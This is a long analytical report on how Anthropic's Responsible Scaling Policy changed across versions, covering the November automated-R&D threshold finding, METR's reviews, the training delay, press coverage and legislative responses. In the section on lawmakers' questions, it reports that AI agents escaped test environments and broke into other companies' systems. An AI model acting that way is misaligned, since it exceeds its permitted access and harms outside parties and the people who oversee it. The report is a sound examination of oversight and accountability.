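- The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, an increase of 0.9.
- If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, it added 0.72, and other factors added 0.18.
- Without AI, the pace would therefore be 1.18, and AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

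Overall progress would need to be about 2.7 times as fast as before for AI to have doubled the pace at the same 80 percent share. That is near the top of METR's interval, so a doubling is possible, but the published numbers are not enough to establish it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quoted Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy.

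METR also published a review that day of the automated R&D section in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic had written in the report that leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2." METR calculated from figures in the unredacted version that the factor was 1.97. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but readers were unlikely to guess that the factor was so close to 2, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

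Anthropic could therefore have argued in November that it was still just short of the threshold. Instead, it counted expected progress and declared the threshold met, which is some evidence that it did not choose the most convenient reading of its rule. The finding also had milder consequences than it would have had under the old policy, which could have required expensive safeguards or a pause. The coming share sale also gave Anthropic a reason to be candid, because a company can be sued over a misleading prospectus.

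### What version 2.2 would have required

AI R&D-4, the lower of the two AI research thresholds that Anthropic set in version 2.2, covered models that could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had already found it hard to rule out this capability in February, and by August Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research work under human supervision. Anthropic would probably have been unable to show that Mythos 5.2 was well below the threshold.

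The consequences at that level were manageable. Anthropic needed ASL-3 security, which it said it had, and a written case on misaligned goals, similar in much of its content to its current Risk Reports.

The November finding more closely matches AI R&D-5, the threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, which required at least ASL-4 security. Version 2.2 put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so an assessment as uncertain as the one for Mythos 5.2 would probably have triggered that requirement.

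The next table shows how both sets of rules apply to Anthropic's position in November, assuming it could not rule out AI R&D-5 and did not yet have ASL-4 security.

| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic release Mythos 5.2? | Probably only with temporary security measures as strong as ASL-4 | Yes, with a published discussion of the risks |
| Could it start training a more capable model? | Yes, but it would probably have to pause once the new model matched Mythos 5.2 | Yes, unless one of the two promises to delay applied |
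| What security did it need? | Protection against theft by states | Research projects toward such protection |
| What did it have to show about misaligned goals? | Probably that it had made the risk acceptable | What its assessments had found |
| Could competitors' behavior excuse it? | Yes, if it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed for regulation | Usually no excuse needed, because less careful competitors already release it from the promises |

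The assumption about security is probably correct but unconfirmed. In February, Karnofsky doubted that Anthropic could reach that level of security soon without a pause, and at the end of November the company was still delaying a training run, partly to protect its weights better.

The word "probably" appears so often in the table because Anthropic had not finished the old rules. It wrote the procedure for missing safeguards, including the pause, only for models that needed ASL-3. Extending that procedure to ASL-4 fits the policy's general promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic never explained how that would work. It also never defined ASL-4 security in detail, so nobody can say exactly how far short Anthropic's security fell.

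The thresholds also measured different things. AI R&D-5 was about what a particular model could do, while the November finding was about a trend and models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic had measured dramatic acceleration in effective compute, while METR's 1.9 comes from test scores, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. A defender of Anthropic could reasonably argue that Mythos 5.2 was below AI R&D-5 even though the company expected to meet its newer threshold.

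Anthropic also might not have paused. It could have used the exception for careless competitors or amended the policy, as it did before releasing Claude Opus 4. Either step would have required the company to say publicly that it was relaxing a safeguard, and the board would have had to approve an amendment. Under version 3.4, Anthropic did not have to relax a safeguard to continue.

### What Anthropic had done under the current rules

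Meeting the threshold triggers the policy's five undertakings, which range from security research to reporting. Rodriguez understood these as steps Anthropic planned to have taken by the time it reached the threshold. On that reading, the company should have had most of the work ready on November 10 instead of starting to evaluate the implications then.

Anthropic had made uneven progress. It had met the related Roadmap goal on finding jailbreaks and retired the one on Claude's constitution. It had also largely planned a highly secure research environment, but planning one is much easier than running a company inside it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that by the end of November, Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more of its research into similar environments.

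Less is known about Anthropic's plan to keep central records of AI development, which it calls "eyes on everything." The company had a pressing reason to finish it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that as Claude took over more of the work, the organization "may lose visibility across certain processes," and that those processes could become hard for any group of people to understand and control.

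Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, but did not identify the measures. On November 5, McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where the company stood in relation to the policy and what new safety steps it was taking. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by about mid-February 2027, six months after the last one.

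Anthropic had done most on outside review, though largely by choice. In its May review of the February Risk Report, METR did not think the automated R&D section adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

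METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's argument also depended on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. Anthropic had not asked METR to judge whether it was right to leave this material out, and METR did not do so. According to Webull, Anthropic said in August that it had become less confident that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models. This brought Anthropic closer to METR's position, but there is no direct evidence that the May review caused the change.

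METR's access later improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment staff. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The 11-week study was a separate project, and its looser redaction terms allowed Anthropic to remove so much from it.

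The determination may soon make some reviews compulsory, since the policy requires them for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. But Anthropic based its finding on what it expected to happen, and it had just said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. If it decides that its internal models don't meet it either, it could argue that the next report does not cover a highly capable model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could settle the matter by requesting a review.

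Anthropic does not appear to have revised the policy itself in November, though it was considering an update.

### The Future of Life Institute's statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning the company's pursuit of recursive self-improvement and calling for limits on its political influence. According to Techkoll, the signatories included the authors Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. The institute said Nobel laureates and Fields medalists had also signed.

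Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, called Anthropic the worst offender in taking risks with self-improving AI. He claimed its leaders warned the public about uncontrollable systems while privately telling potential investors that self-improvement was their competitive advantage. He urged people to consider whether the return on the shares was worth risking the lives of their loved ones.

The claim about private conversations comes from Tegmark. Anthropic had publicly told the same investors about both the acceleration and the danger of losing oversight, so it was not hiding the issue from them. His broader objection does not depend on what Anthropic told investors. The signatories opposed the race toward AI that builds itself, and a company could follow version 3.4 exactly and still be in that race.

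### Did the policy require the delayed training run?

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of its next training run by at least six weeks, and longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. No safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the decision. He wrote that the company had acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety," as quoted in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

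Anthropic had already moved several dozen employees to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It was improving its training data and had begun to check, before adopting major new training methods, whether they would make models harder to monitor.

The policy very probably did not require the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineering blog post, pointed out that Anthropic had already disclosed its decision to delay by "more than a month" in its October 26 prospectus. That was 15 days before Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The company may have been preparing for a threshold it expected to meet, but Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and did not say that any rule required it.

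The two promises to delay also do not seem to apply. One holds only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, and Amodei wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other holds only if every close competitor is careful, which would be difficult to reconcile with his warning that even one careless company could endanger the public. That leaves Anthropic's statement in version 3.4 that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other situations, which allows a delay like this but does not require it.

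The policy's thresholds depend on what models can do and how fast they are improving, so Anthropic can meet one even if nothing has gone wrong. Amodei's remark that there had been no incident therefore does not affect this answer.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could have started training in November but would have had to stop once the new model matched the capabilities of one it could not yet secure. The delay Amodei announced began earlier in the process, which is more cautious, but he set no published security standard that Anthropic must meet before it starts training.

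Tech Trenches also noted that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see when training began. It still believed that Anthropic had postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It was more skeptical that the delay had hurt the company. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on schedule, and its shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, since an index provider was adding the stock that day and funds that track the index had to buy it. Amodei's argument that six weeks is substantial depends on how close behind competitors are, and the delay will set Anthropic back more if they do not slow down too.

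Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. The wait could matter a lot if AI really accounts for most of the speedup, because it limits how quickly each model contributes to the next. But it does not apply to work on security, alignment and safety once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Some research improves both safety and capabilities, and Anthropic decides how to classify each project.

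Amodei hoped to formalize these measures eventually. Until Anthropic writes them into the policy, however, it can shorten the training delay or drop the 14-day wait without a board vote or a changelog entry.

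## How did reporters cover the revisions?

Press coverage of the revisions was uneven. In 2025, an independent journalist and a forum writer pointed out changes that Anthropic had called minor. In February 2026, company officials told Time magazine about version 3.0, and other large outlets reported it almost at once.

Time posted "Exclusive: Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge" at 3 p.m. Eastern on February 24, the day the new version took effect, according to Issuepedia's wiki entry on the article, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments," which Mowshowitz considered typical of the coverage. Semafor published a short item. Business Insider obtained a statement from Anthropic, and Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) includes parts of it. Many local outlets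 republished a CNN story; CP24's copy is *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026).

The table below is based on web searches, so it may omit some articles, and the critic in each row may not have been the first. "Not searched" means that there was no specific search for that item.

| Version | How Anthropic described it | Earliest known critic to call it a loosening | Days after it took effect | Established news outlets | Headline verb |
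|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | "More flexible and nuanced" | Stein-Perlman or SaferAI | Unclear | Not searched | "Updates" (ETCentric, trade press) |
| 2.1 | "Minor updates" | Lovely, in Obsolete | 52 | Not searched | "Backpedalling" (Obsolete) |
| 2.2 | "A minor revision" | Greenblatt | 9 | Not searched | Not searched |
| 3.0 | "A comprehensive rewrite" | Time | 0 | Time, The Wall Street Journal, CNN, Semafor, Business Insider and others | "Drops," "dials back," "ditches," "eases" |
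| 3.1 | "Two minor updates" | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| 3.2 | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not a loosening | Does not apply | Not searched | Not searched |
| 3.3 | Weapons threshold revised "to better track the threat model of concern" | iXBT | At least 80 | Not searched | Not searched |
| 3.4 | Research threshold revised for the same stated reason | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |

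A few general searches found no article by an established outlet about versions 3.1 to 3.4, though this is only weak evidence that none exists. Reporters had a second chance to notice these changes when Anthropic listed them near the front of its August Risk Report. The Russian site iXBT noticed the new weapons threshold there, but gave it one sentence in an article about the failure of Anthropic's bioweapons filters.

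### The launch of Claude Opus 4

On May 22, 2025, Time published an article about Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic had announced the model. The magazine took it down, then restored it at about 9:45 a.m. Pacific time, just as the model became available. Lovely noted in Obsolete that the restored article was timestamped 6:45 a.m. Pacific, which is 9:45 a.m. Eastern, and inferred that someone had mixed up the time zones. If he was right, Time withdrew the article because of a scheduling error rather than a problem with its content.

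Time reported that Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections because of Opus 4, and Kaplan talked to the magazine about the danger of biological weapons. According to Lovely, Time also pointed out that Anthropic judged its own compliance.

It is unclear whether Time or other large outlets mentioned the March and May revisions in their launch stories, so there is no fair basis for claiming that the mainstream press missed them. The main news that day was that Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, which would have made it easy to overlook two earlier changes that weakened the policy.

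Lovely's article that day is the earliest known report that Anthropic had dropped its promise about ASL-4. He mentioned that Anthropic had last updated the policy on May 14, but not that the update changed the exemption for insiders. Although he was looking for weakened commitments, he seems to have overlooked this change, which was in a footnote. Greenblatt pointed it out the next day.

Anthropic made these two revisions 44 days apart, but critics raised both within about a day of the launch. They were probably reading the policy because a new model had come out, not because Anthropic had revised it. The launch also made the old promise about ASL-4 newsworthy, because there was now a model it might have applied to.

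### How the February story spread

Many of the February articles drew on the same two sources, Anthropic's announcement and Kaplan's interview with Time. CNN asked Anthropic for comment, got no immediate reply, and quoted Kaplan's remarks to Time. His remark about competitors "blazing ahead" also appeared in Semafor, Firstpost and PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

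Fewer reporters examined the change for themselves than the number of headlines suggests. *Anthropic goes to war*, a page on the news aggregator Ground News, groups copies of CNN's story by headline. Twelve outlets, including the Cincinnati station WLWT, used "loosens," and ten, including KIFI, used "ditches," so 22 outlets ran the same story. CNN's reporters wrote in the first sentence that Anthropic was "loosening" its core principle.

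Other headline writers chose milder or harsher words:

- "Narrows" is the verb used by Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*.
- "Revises" appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.
- "Weakens" appears in Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*.
- "Scales back" appears in a news digest, GigaLaw's *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment*.

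"Narrows" is partly accurate, because Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations. But those situations are so limited that "drops" better conveys how much changed.

The next table compares five articles about version 3.0.

| Outlet | Mentioned the remaining promises to delay? | Quoted Kaplan's interview? | Mentioned the Pentagon dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | No | Yes | Yes, but called a link "not clear" |
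| Semafor | No | Yes | No |
| The Indian Express | Partly | No | Yes, as background |
| Firstpost | No | Yes | Yes, with a source who denied a link |
| PC Gamer | No | Yes | No |

### What did the February articles get right and wrong?

The coverage was right about the main point, that Anthropic had promised to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards and no longer made that promise in general. The Journal's summary was that Anthropic had retreated because of competition. Mowshowitz thought this left a lot out but said it "doesn't seem wrong."

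Most articles left out the two remaining promises to delay. Reporters could have found them by opening version 3.0 of the policy, whose table of contents lists an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors." PC Gamer went further and wrote that Anthropic had replaced explicit references to pausing with softer language about "responsible development," which gave readers the impression that nothing was left of the old rule.

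Leaving out the two promises did not mislead readers much about what Anthropic would do in practice, because both are so narrow that neither seems to have applied even in November. But readers who wanted to know what the company could still be held to needed that information.

The Indian Express was more accurate, reporting that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was comparable or better. GigaLaw gave the same condition. Both captured the main idea that Anthropic's restraint now depends on its rivals, but a competitor needs only to be close to building such a model rather than to have released one, and Anthropic may still have to match its rivals if all of them are careful. More importantly, someone who read only the Indian Express would reasonably conclude that Anthropic still promised not to be the first to build a dangerous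 model of any kind, when its remaining promises cover only models that reach the automated R&D threshold.

Several outlets also made the old promise sound firmer than it was. Semafor wrote that Anthropic would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be "certain" that AI would be safe, and Engadget described safety guidelines that had to be "guaranteed in advance." But Anthropic had promised in version 2.2 to keep risks "below acceptable levels," which allows some risk, and the promise covered only models capable of causing catastrophic harm. GigaLaw wrote that Anthropic "previously paused development work" on dangerous models. Anthropic had promised to do this, but there is no sign that it had ever paused under the policy by then.

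None of the five articles mentioned that since October 2024 the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Leaving this out made the change look more abrupt. Karnofsky had made a similar point on the day of the release in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

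CNN described the new policy as "a nonbinding safety framework." As evidence, it quoted Anthropic's statement that "rather than being hard commitments, these are public goals." That statement was about the Frontier Safety Roadmap, while other parts of version 3.0, such as the schedule for Risk Reports and the rules for outside review, were still requirements that Anthropic set for itself. Like the earlier versions, the policy as a whole was not legally binding.

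Some reports also suggested that Anthropic was removing protections it already had. Engadget wrote that the company was changing its policy "to lower safety guardrails," and Firstpost said the guardrails "appear to be coming off." Anthropic had withdrawn promises about future models but, as GovAI emphasized, had not lowered any existing safeguards.

Reporters also made smaller mistakes. The Indian Express reported that Risk Reports would be subject to external review, although version 3.0 required a review only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. It also wrote that Anthropic had revised the policy "to better align with" a regulatory environment that favored growth. But Anthropic had complained about that environment and said, in a statement quoted by Firstpost, that government involvement in AI safety was "both necessary and achievable." PC Gamer called the Roadmap a "Frontier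 Safety Framework," which is the name of Google DeepMind's policy.

Later events showed why dropping a promise to pause should not be confused with deciding never to pause. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. She had co-written CNN's story about the end of the old commitment nine months earlier.

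The articles included little of the policy's history. CNN called the policy "two-year-old," and The Indian Express compared the new version with the one from two years before. None of the five mentioned that Anthropic had already loosened the policy in October 2024, March 2025 or May 2025. One exception in the wider coverage came from a nonprofit rather than a news organization. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* placed version 3.0 in a trend of AI companies weakening their commitments and stated that Anthropic had "repeatedly removed" its own.

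### Did reporters confuse the policy with the Pentagon dispute?

Anthropic released version 3.0 during a public fight with the US Department of Defense. That same Tuesday, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to loosen the company's restrictions on military use of its models. CNN reported that Anthropic risked losing a $200 million contract and being put on what was effectively a government blacklist. A source told CNN that the company would not give way on AI-controlled weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans.

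These restrictions were in Anthropic's usage policies, which state what customers may do with its models, not in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Indian Express distinguished between the two. In an article about Anthropic loosening its safety policy, CNN wrote that Hegseth wanted Anthropic to "roll back the company's AI safeguards." A reader could easily have concluded that the company had just done what the Pentagon asked. Firstpost got the demand backward, reporting that Hegseth wanted Anthropic to "reinstate" some safeguards.

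CNN also gave two dates for the ultimatum. It wrote that Hegseth had met Amodei on Tuesday, the day of the announcement, but later that the policy change came "a day after" he set the deadline. The Indian Express also dated the ultimatum to Tuesday, February 24. If the ultimatum had come first, it would look more like a cause of the policy change.

Engadget linked the policy change to the Pentagon's pressure most closely. Its full headline described the change as coming "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign," and the article stressed that Anthropic had chosen the day the Hegseth news broke. The evidence for a connection is thin. Firstpost noted that a source familiar with the matter had told reporters the timing was unrelated. SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* reported that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, attributed the shift to Anthropic's confidence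 in its product and not to military pressure. Horowitz was giving an outsider's opinion, and the anonymous source may have had a reason to protect the company.

There are better reasons to doubt that the Pentagon caused the change. Karnofsky had pushed for it for about a year, and Anthropic could hardly have written a new policy within hours of an ultimatum. Time had also already interviewed Kaplan for the story it published that afternoon, so Anthropic had probably set the date in advance. Two days later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's final demand (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). Anthropic would probably not have refused that demand if it had rewritten its safety policy to satisfy the military. The dispute could still have influenced how or when Anthropic presented the change.

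### Why was the attention so uneven?

The simplest explanation is that most of the revisions were hard to turn into a news story. A reporter explaining version 2.2 would have had to introduce model weights, ASL-3 and the difference between two kinds of insider. The main change in version 3.0 fits in a sentence: Anthropic had promised to stop in certain circumstances and dropped that promise. The later revisions fit this explanation, since they mostly changed definitions and reporting rules, and established outlets seem to have paid them little attention.

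Version 2.0 would be a useful test of what draws coverage, because Anthropic rewrote most of the policy and announced it publicly but kept the core promise. If large outlets ignored it, the size of a revision probably matters less to reporters than whether Anthropic drops something readers recognize. Finding out whether they ignored it would require a search for their coverage.

Anthropic's own descriptions may also have discouraged reporters from covering the revisions. Anthropic called versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.1 minor, and its April 2 entry on the updates page opened with two safety goals it had achieved before describing the changes in version 3.1. But it did not call versions 3.3 or 3.4 minor as a whole. If those two versions received no more coverage than the others, a revision could go unnoticed even without being called minor.

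The effect of the label "minor" is hard to separate from that of the subject, because Anthropic mostly used the label for technical changes. Version 2.1 is the best case for telling them apart. Anthropic withdrew its promise to define ASL-4 first, which is not especially hard to explain, and Lovely wrote an article about it. Yet the earliest known report came 52 days after the change. This suggests that presentation mattered, although the word "minor" was probably a smaller obstacle than the web summary, which left out the old promise.

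The interview with Kaplan clearly affected what reporters wrote in February, since four of the five articles quoted it. It is harder to say whether they would have covered version 3.0 without it, because Anthropic had also published an announcement, from which CNN and others took much of their material. Kaplan had also spoken to Time in May 2025, at most eight days after version 2.2 took effect, but Obsolete's account of that interview is about the new model's dangers. An interview can bring attention to a policy change if the company wants to discuss it, but access to an executive does not by itself lead reporters to a footnote.

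The Pentagon dispute was not necessary for coverage either, since Semafor and PC Gamer reported the change without mentioning it. The dispute probably helped the story spread further, as local stations ran a CNN headline that combined the policy with the "red line fight." Its effect cannot be separated from that of other events in the same week, and there was no similar dispute over the 2025 revisions to compare it with.

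Reporters took an interest partly because Anthropic was known for emphasizing safety. CNN called the announcement "surprising" because the company had described itself as the AI company with a "soul," and PC Gamer considered Anthropic arguably the last major developer to emphasize its safety responsibilities. Some experts disputed this reputation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* excerpts a news story in which she argued that the company had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

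But Anthropic already had this reputation in 2025, so reputation alone cannot explain why one revision made headlines and another did not. The company had become more prominent by February 2026, when investors valued it at $380 billion. Its prominence might explain some of the difference from 2025, but not the apparent drop in attention from April onward, when Anthropic was at least as well known. Checking whether reporters paid as much attention when less safety-focused companies loosened similar promises would be a better test of the reputation explanation.

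## Did lawmakers and regulators question the revisions?

Two members of the US House of Representatives are known to have raised the February 2026 revision publicly, one in a statement and one in a letter. There is no known congressional hearing or official report about any of the revisions. Web searches for this report covered only American officials, so they don't show whether anyone in the British government or the EU institutions asked about the policy.

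American officials paid much less attention to the revisions than to Anthropic's limits on military use of its models and the incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems.

### Questions about the policy itself

Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, responded on February 26, two days after version 3.0 took effect. In a statement published by her office, *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic Over Mass Surveillance* (2026), she said AI companies had a responsibility to "stand by the safeguards they publicly embraced" and added, "Congress is watching."

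But Foushee described the revision as a response to pressure from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and there is little evidence for that. Her only specific request was that Hegseth withdraw his demands. She did not ask Anthropic to explain or restore anything.

Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Amodei to ask why Anthropic had rolled back certain internal safety protocols, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (April 2, 2026). He wrote after source material for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked for the second time in just over a year. Axios' description of the protocols is vague, but AI Productivity, a technology site, reported that he meant the February removal of the commitment to halt development. AllMind's *House Democrat pushes Anthropic on safety protocols, source code leak*, a short news summary, made the same connection.

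Gottheimer's main concern was national security. He feared that rivals would copy Claude and that the United States would lose its advantage. He also supported Anthropic against the Pentagon. Anthropic publicly blamed the leak on human error and said the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data. It is not known to have publicly answered his question about the policy.

Officials had an earlier chance to ask in June 2025, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark testified before a House committee six weeks after the company narrowed its protection against insiders. Representative Haley Stevens asked afterward, in a written question published by the US Congress (2025), about DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that had answered dangerous questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's tests. She contrasted it with Claude, which refused them. No official is known to have asked about the insider change,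 then or later.

### Questions about conduct

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. Twenty-two House members wrote to Anthropic and 29 wrote to OpenAI on August 10, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). The lawmakers also called for hearings on the incidents.

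The letter to Anthropic, published by Rep. Greg Casar's office, asked how long the models had operated outside their intended environment and when the company could have stopped them. It also asked whether Anthropic used the same models internally and why its testing partner, Irregular, had not detected the incidents. None of these questions depended on knowledge of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

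Anthropic replied on August 24. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Greg Casar's office complained that the reply did not address whether Anthropic would commit to guardrails that guaranteed no recurrence, or whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before such guardrails existed. The second question is close to the subject of the February revision. Before that revision, Anthropic could have answered it by citing its general written commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

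Lawmakers also responded to Amodei's September essay about slowing AI development. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents. Both were reacting to his new pledges, not to the wording of the policy.

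### The Pentagon dispute

The two limits in dispute, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, were also part of Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department. Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth, dated March 23, that gives this sequence of events:

- **July 2025.** The department accepted the restrictions.
- **January 9, 2026.** Hegseth announced that it would contract only with AI companies that permitted "any lawful use" of their models.
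- **February 24.** With his ultimatum, he reportedly threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services.
- **February 27.** After Anthropic refused, he announced that he would apply the label, which Warren said the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries.
- **March 6.** The department told military leaders to remove Anthropic's tools from its systems within 180 days.

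Warren asked Hegseth what evidence supported the label, what milder measures he had considered, and what terms he had offered OpenAI. None of her questions to him concerned the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic could have given up both contract limits without changing the policy, and it kept both when it rewrote the policy.

### What the law requires when a policy changes

No law governed how Anthropic revised the policy until January 1, 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The act requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, follow and publish a safety framework.

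A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification," it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The law does not define "material." It also does not require the state to approve the change, so a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

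Anthropic holds itself to an earlier deadline for the Responsible Scaling Policy, the day a new version takes effect. It does not promise to justify changes, though it has usually given reasons. A legal duty to justify changes might have mattered most in October 2024, when Anthropic's changelog omitted the policy's new treatment of cyberattacks and the footnote about careless competitors.

According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 also prohibits large developers from materially misleading people about catastrophic risks, how they manage those risks, or whether they comply with their own frameworks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Because the ban covers risk management in general, it could apply to a false claim about the Responsible Scaling Policy even if that policy is not the framework the law requires.

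New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to any of the revisions through version 3.4. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and large developers can expect similar duties in New York.

The European Union's AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic signed in 2025. A signatory that updates its safety framework must record what changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office access to the new version within five business days. European officials therefore receive the change directly, while California relies mainly on publication. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter.

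Congress could override some of the state rules, as Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have done. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defended national standards for disclosing tests and reporting incidents, but said Anthropic would revise the bill to clarify what states could still regulate. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill's federal standard was too weak to justify overriding state law.

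### Why Anthropic has two documents

Anthropic's legal framework under SB 53 is its Frontier Compliance Framework, not the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the framework on December 19, 2025, and was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

The company's earlier statements could have led readers to expect a single document. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited the Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalize. It also said developers would have to keep the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties. In its December announcement, Anthropic instead wrote that it would use the new framework to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements," while the Responsible Scaling Policy would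 remain voluntary.

In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as an example, and that it deals with legal definitions in "separate compliance frameworks." SB 53, by contrast, covers certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack carried out by an AI system without meaningful human oversight that caused $2 billion in damage would meet the law's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's.

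Anthropic said the separation would keep the voluntary policy focused on the measures it considers most important and leave the company free to recommend practices that go beyond the law or differ from it. This makes some sense, because if every ambitious goal carried a possible fine, the company's lawyers would probably advise it to set fewer of them.

The promises critics cared about most are outside the document that the law requires Anthropic to follow. In December, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon transparency commitments later as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly withdrew its general promise to pause, citing competition. Because that promise was in the voluntary policy, SB 53's rule on modified frameworks did not clearly apply. Even if the promise had been in the legally required framework, Anthropic could have removed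 it by publishing a justification.

In the list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reprinted, Nathan Calvin called the compliance framework the weaker document and said it had nothing binding on models used inside the company. That would be an important gap, because Anthropic itself expects some of the most serious risks to arise inside the company first. The law partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send summaries of their risk assessments for internal use to the state, but this requirement doesn't limit what they may do.

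The compliance framework is stronger than the Responsible Scaling Policy in some respects. It covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, all of which Anthropic dropped from the policy in February, and the state can penalize the company for failing to follow the framework. Anthropic promises more in other areas under the voluntary policy, such as regular public Risk Reports, but the state cannot directly enforce those promises.

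### If Anthropic made the May 2025 change today

In May 2025, Anthropic stopped promising to protect model weights from employees who had or could request access to the systems that processed the weights. The table shows what would probably happen if Anthropic made the same change under the current rules.

| Document | Would the text have to change? | Whom would Anthropic have to tell? | Could an official object? |
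|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Probably not, if the existing controls stayed as strong | The public, by the effective date, if the text changed | No official has a formal role |
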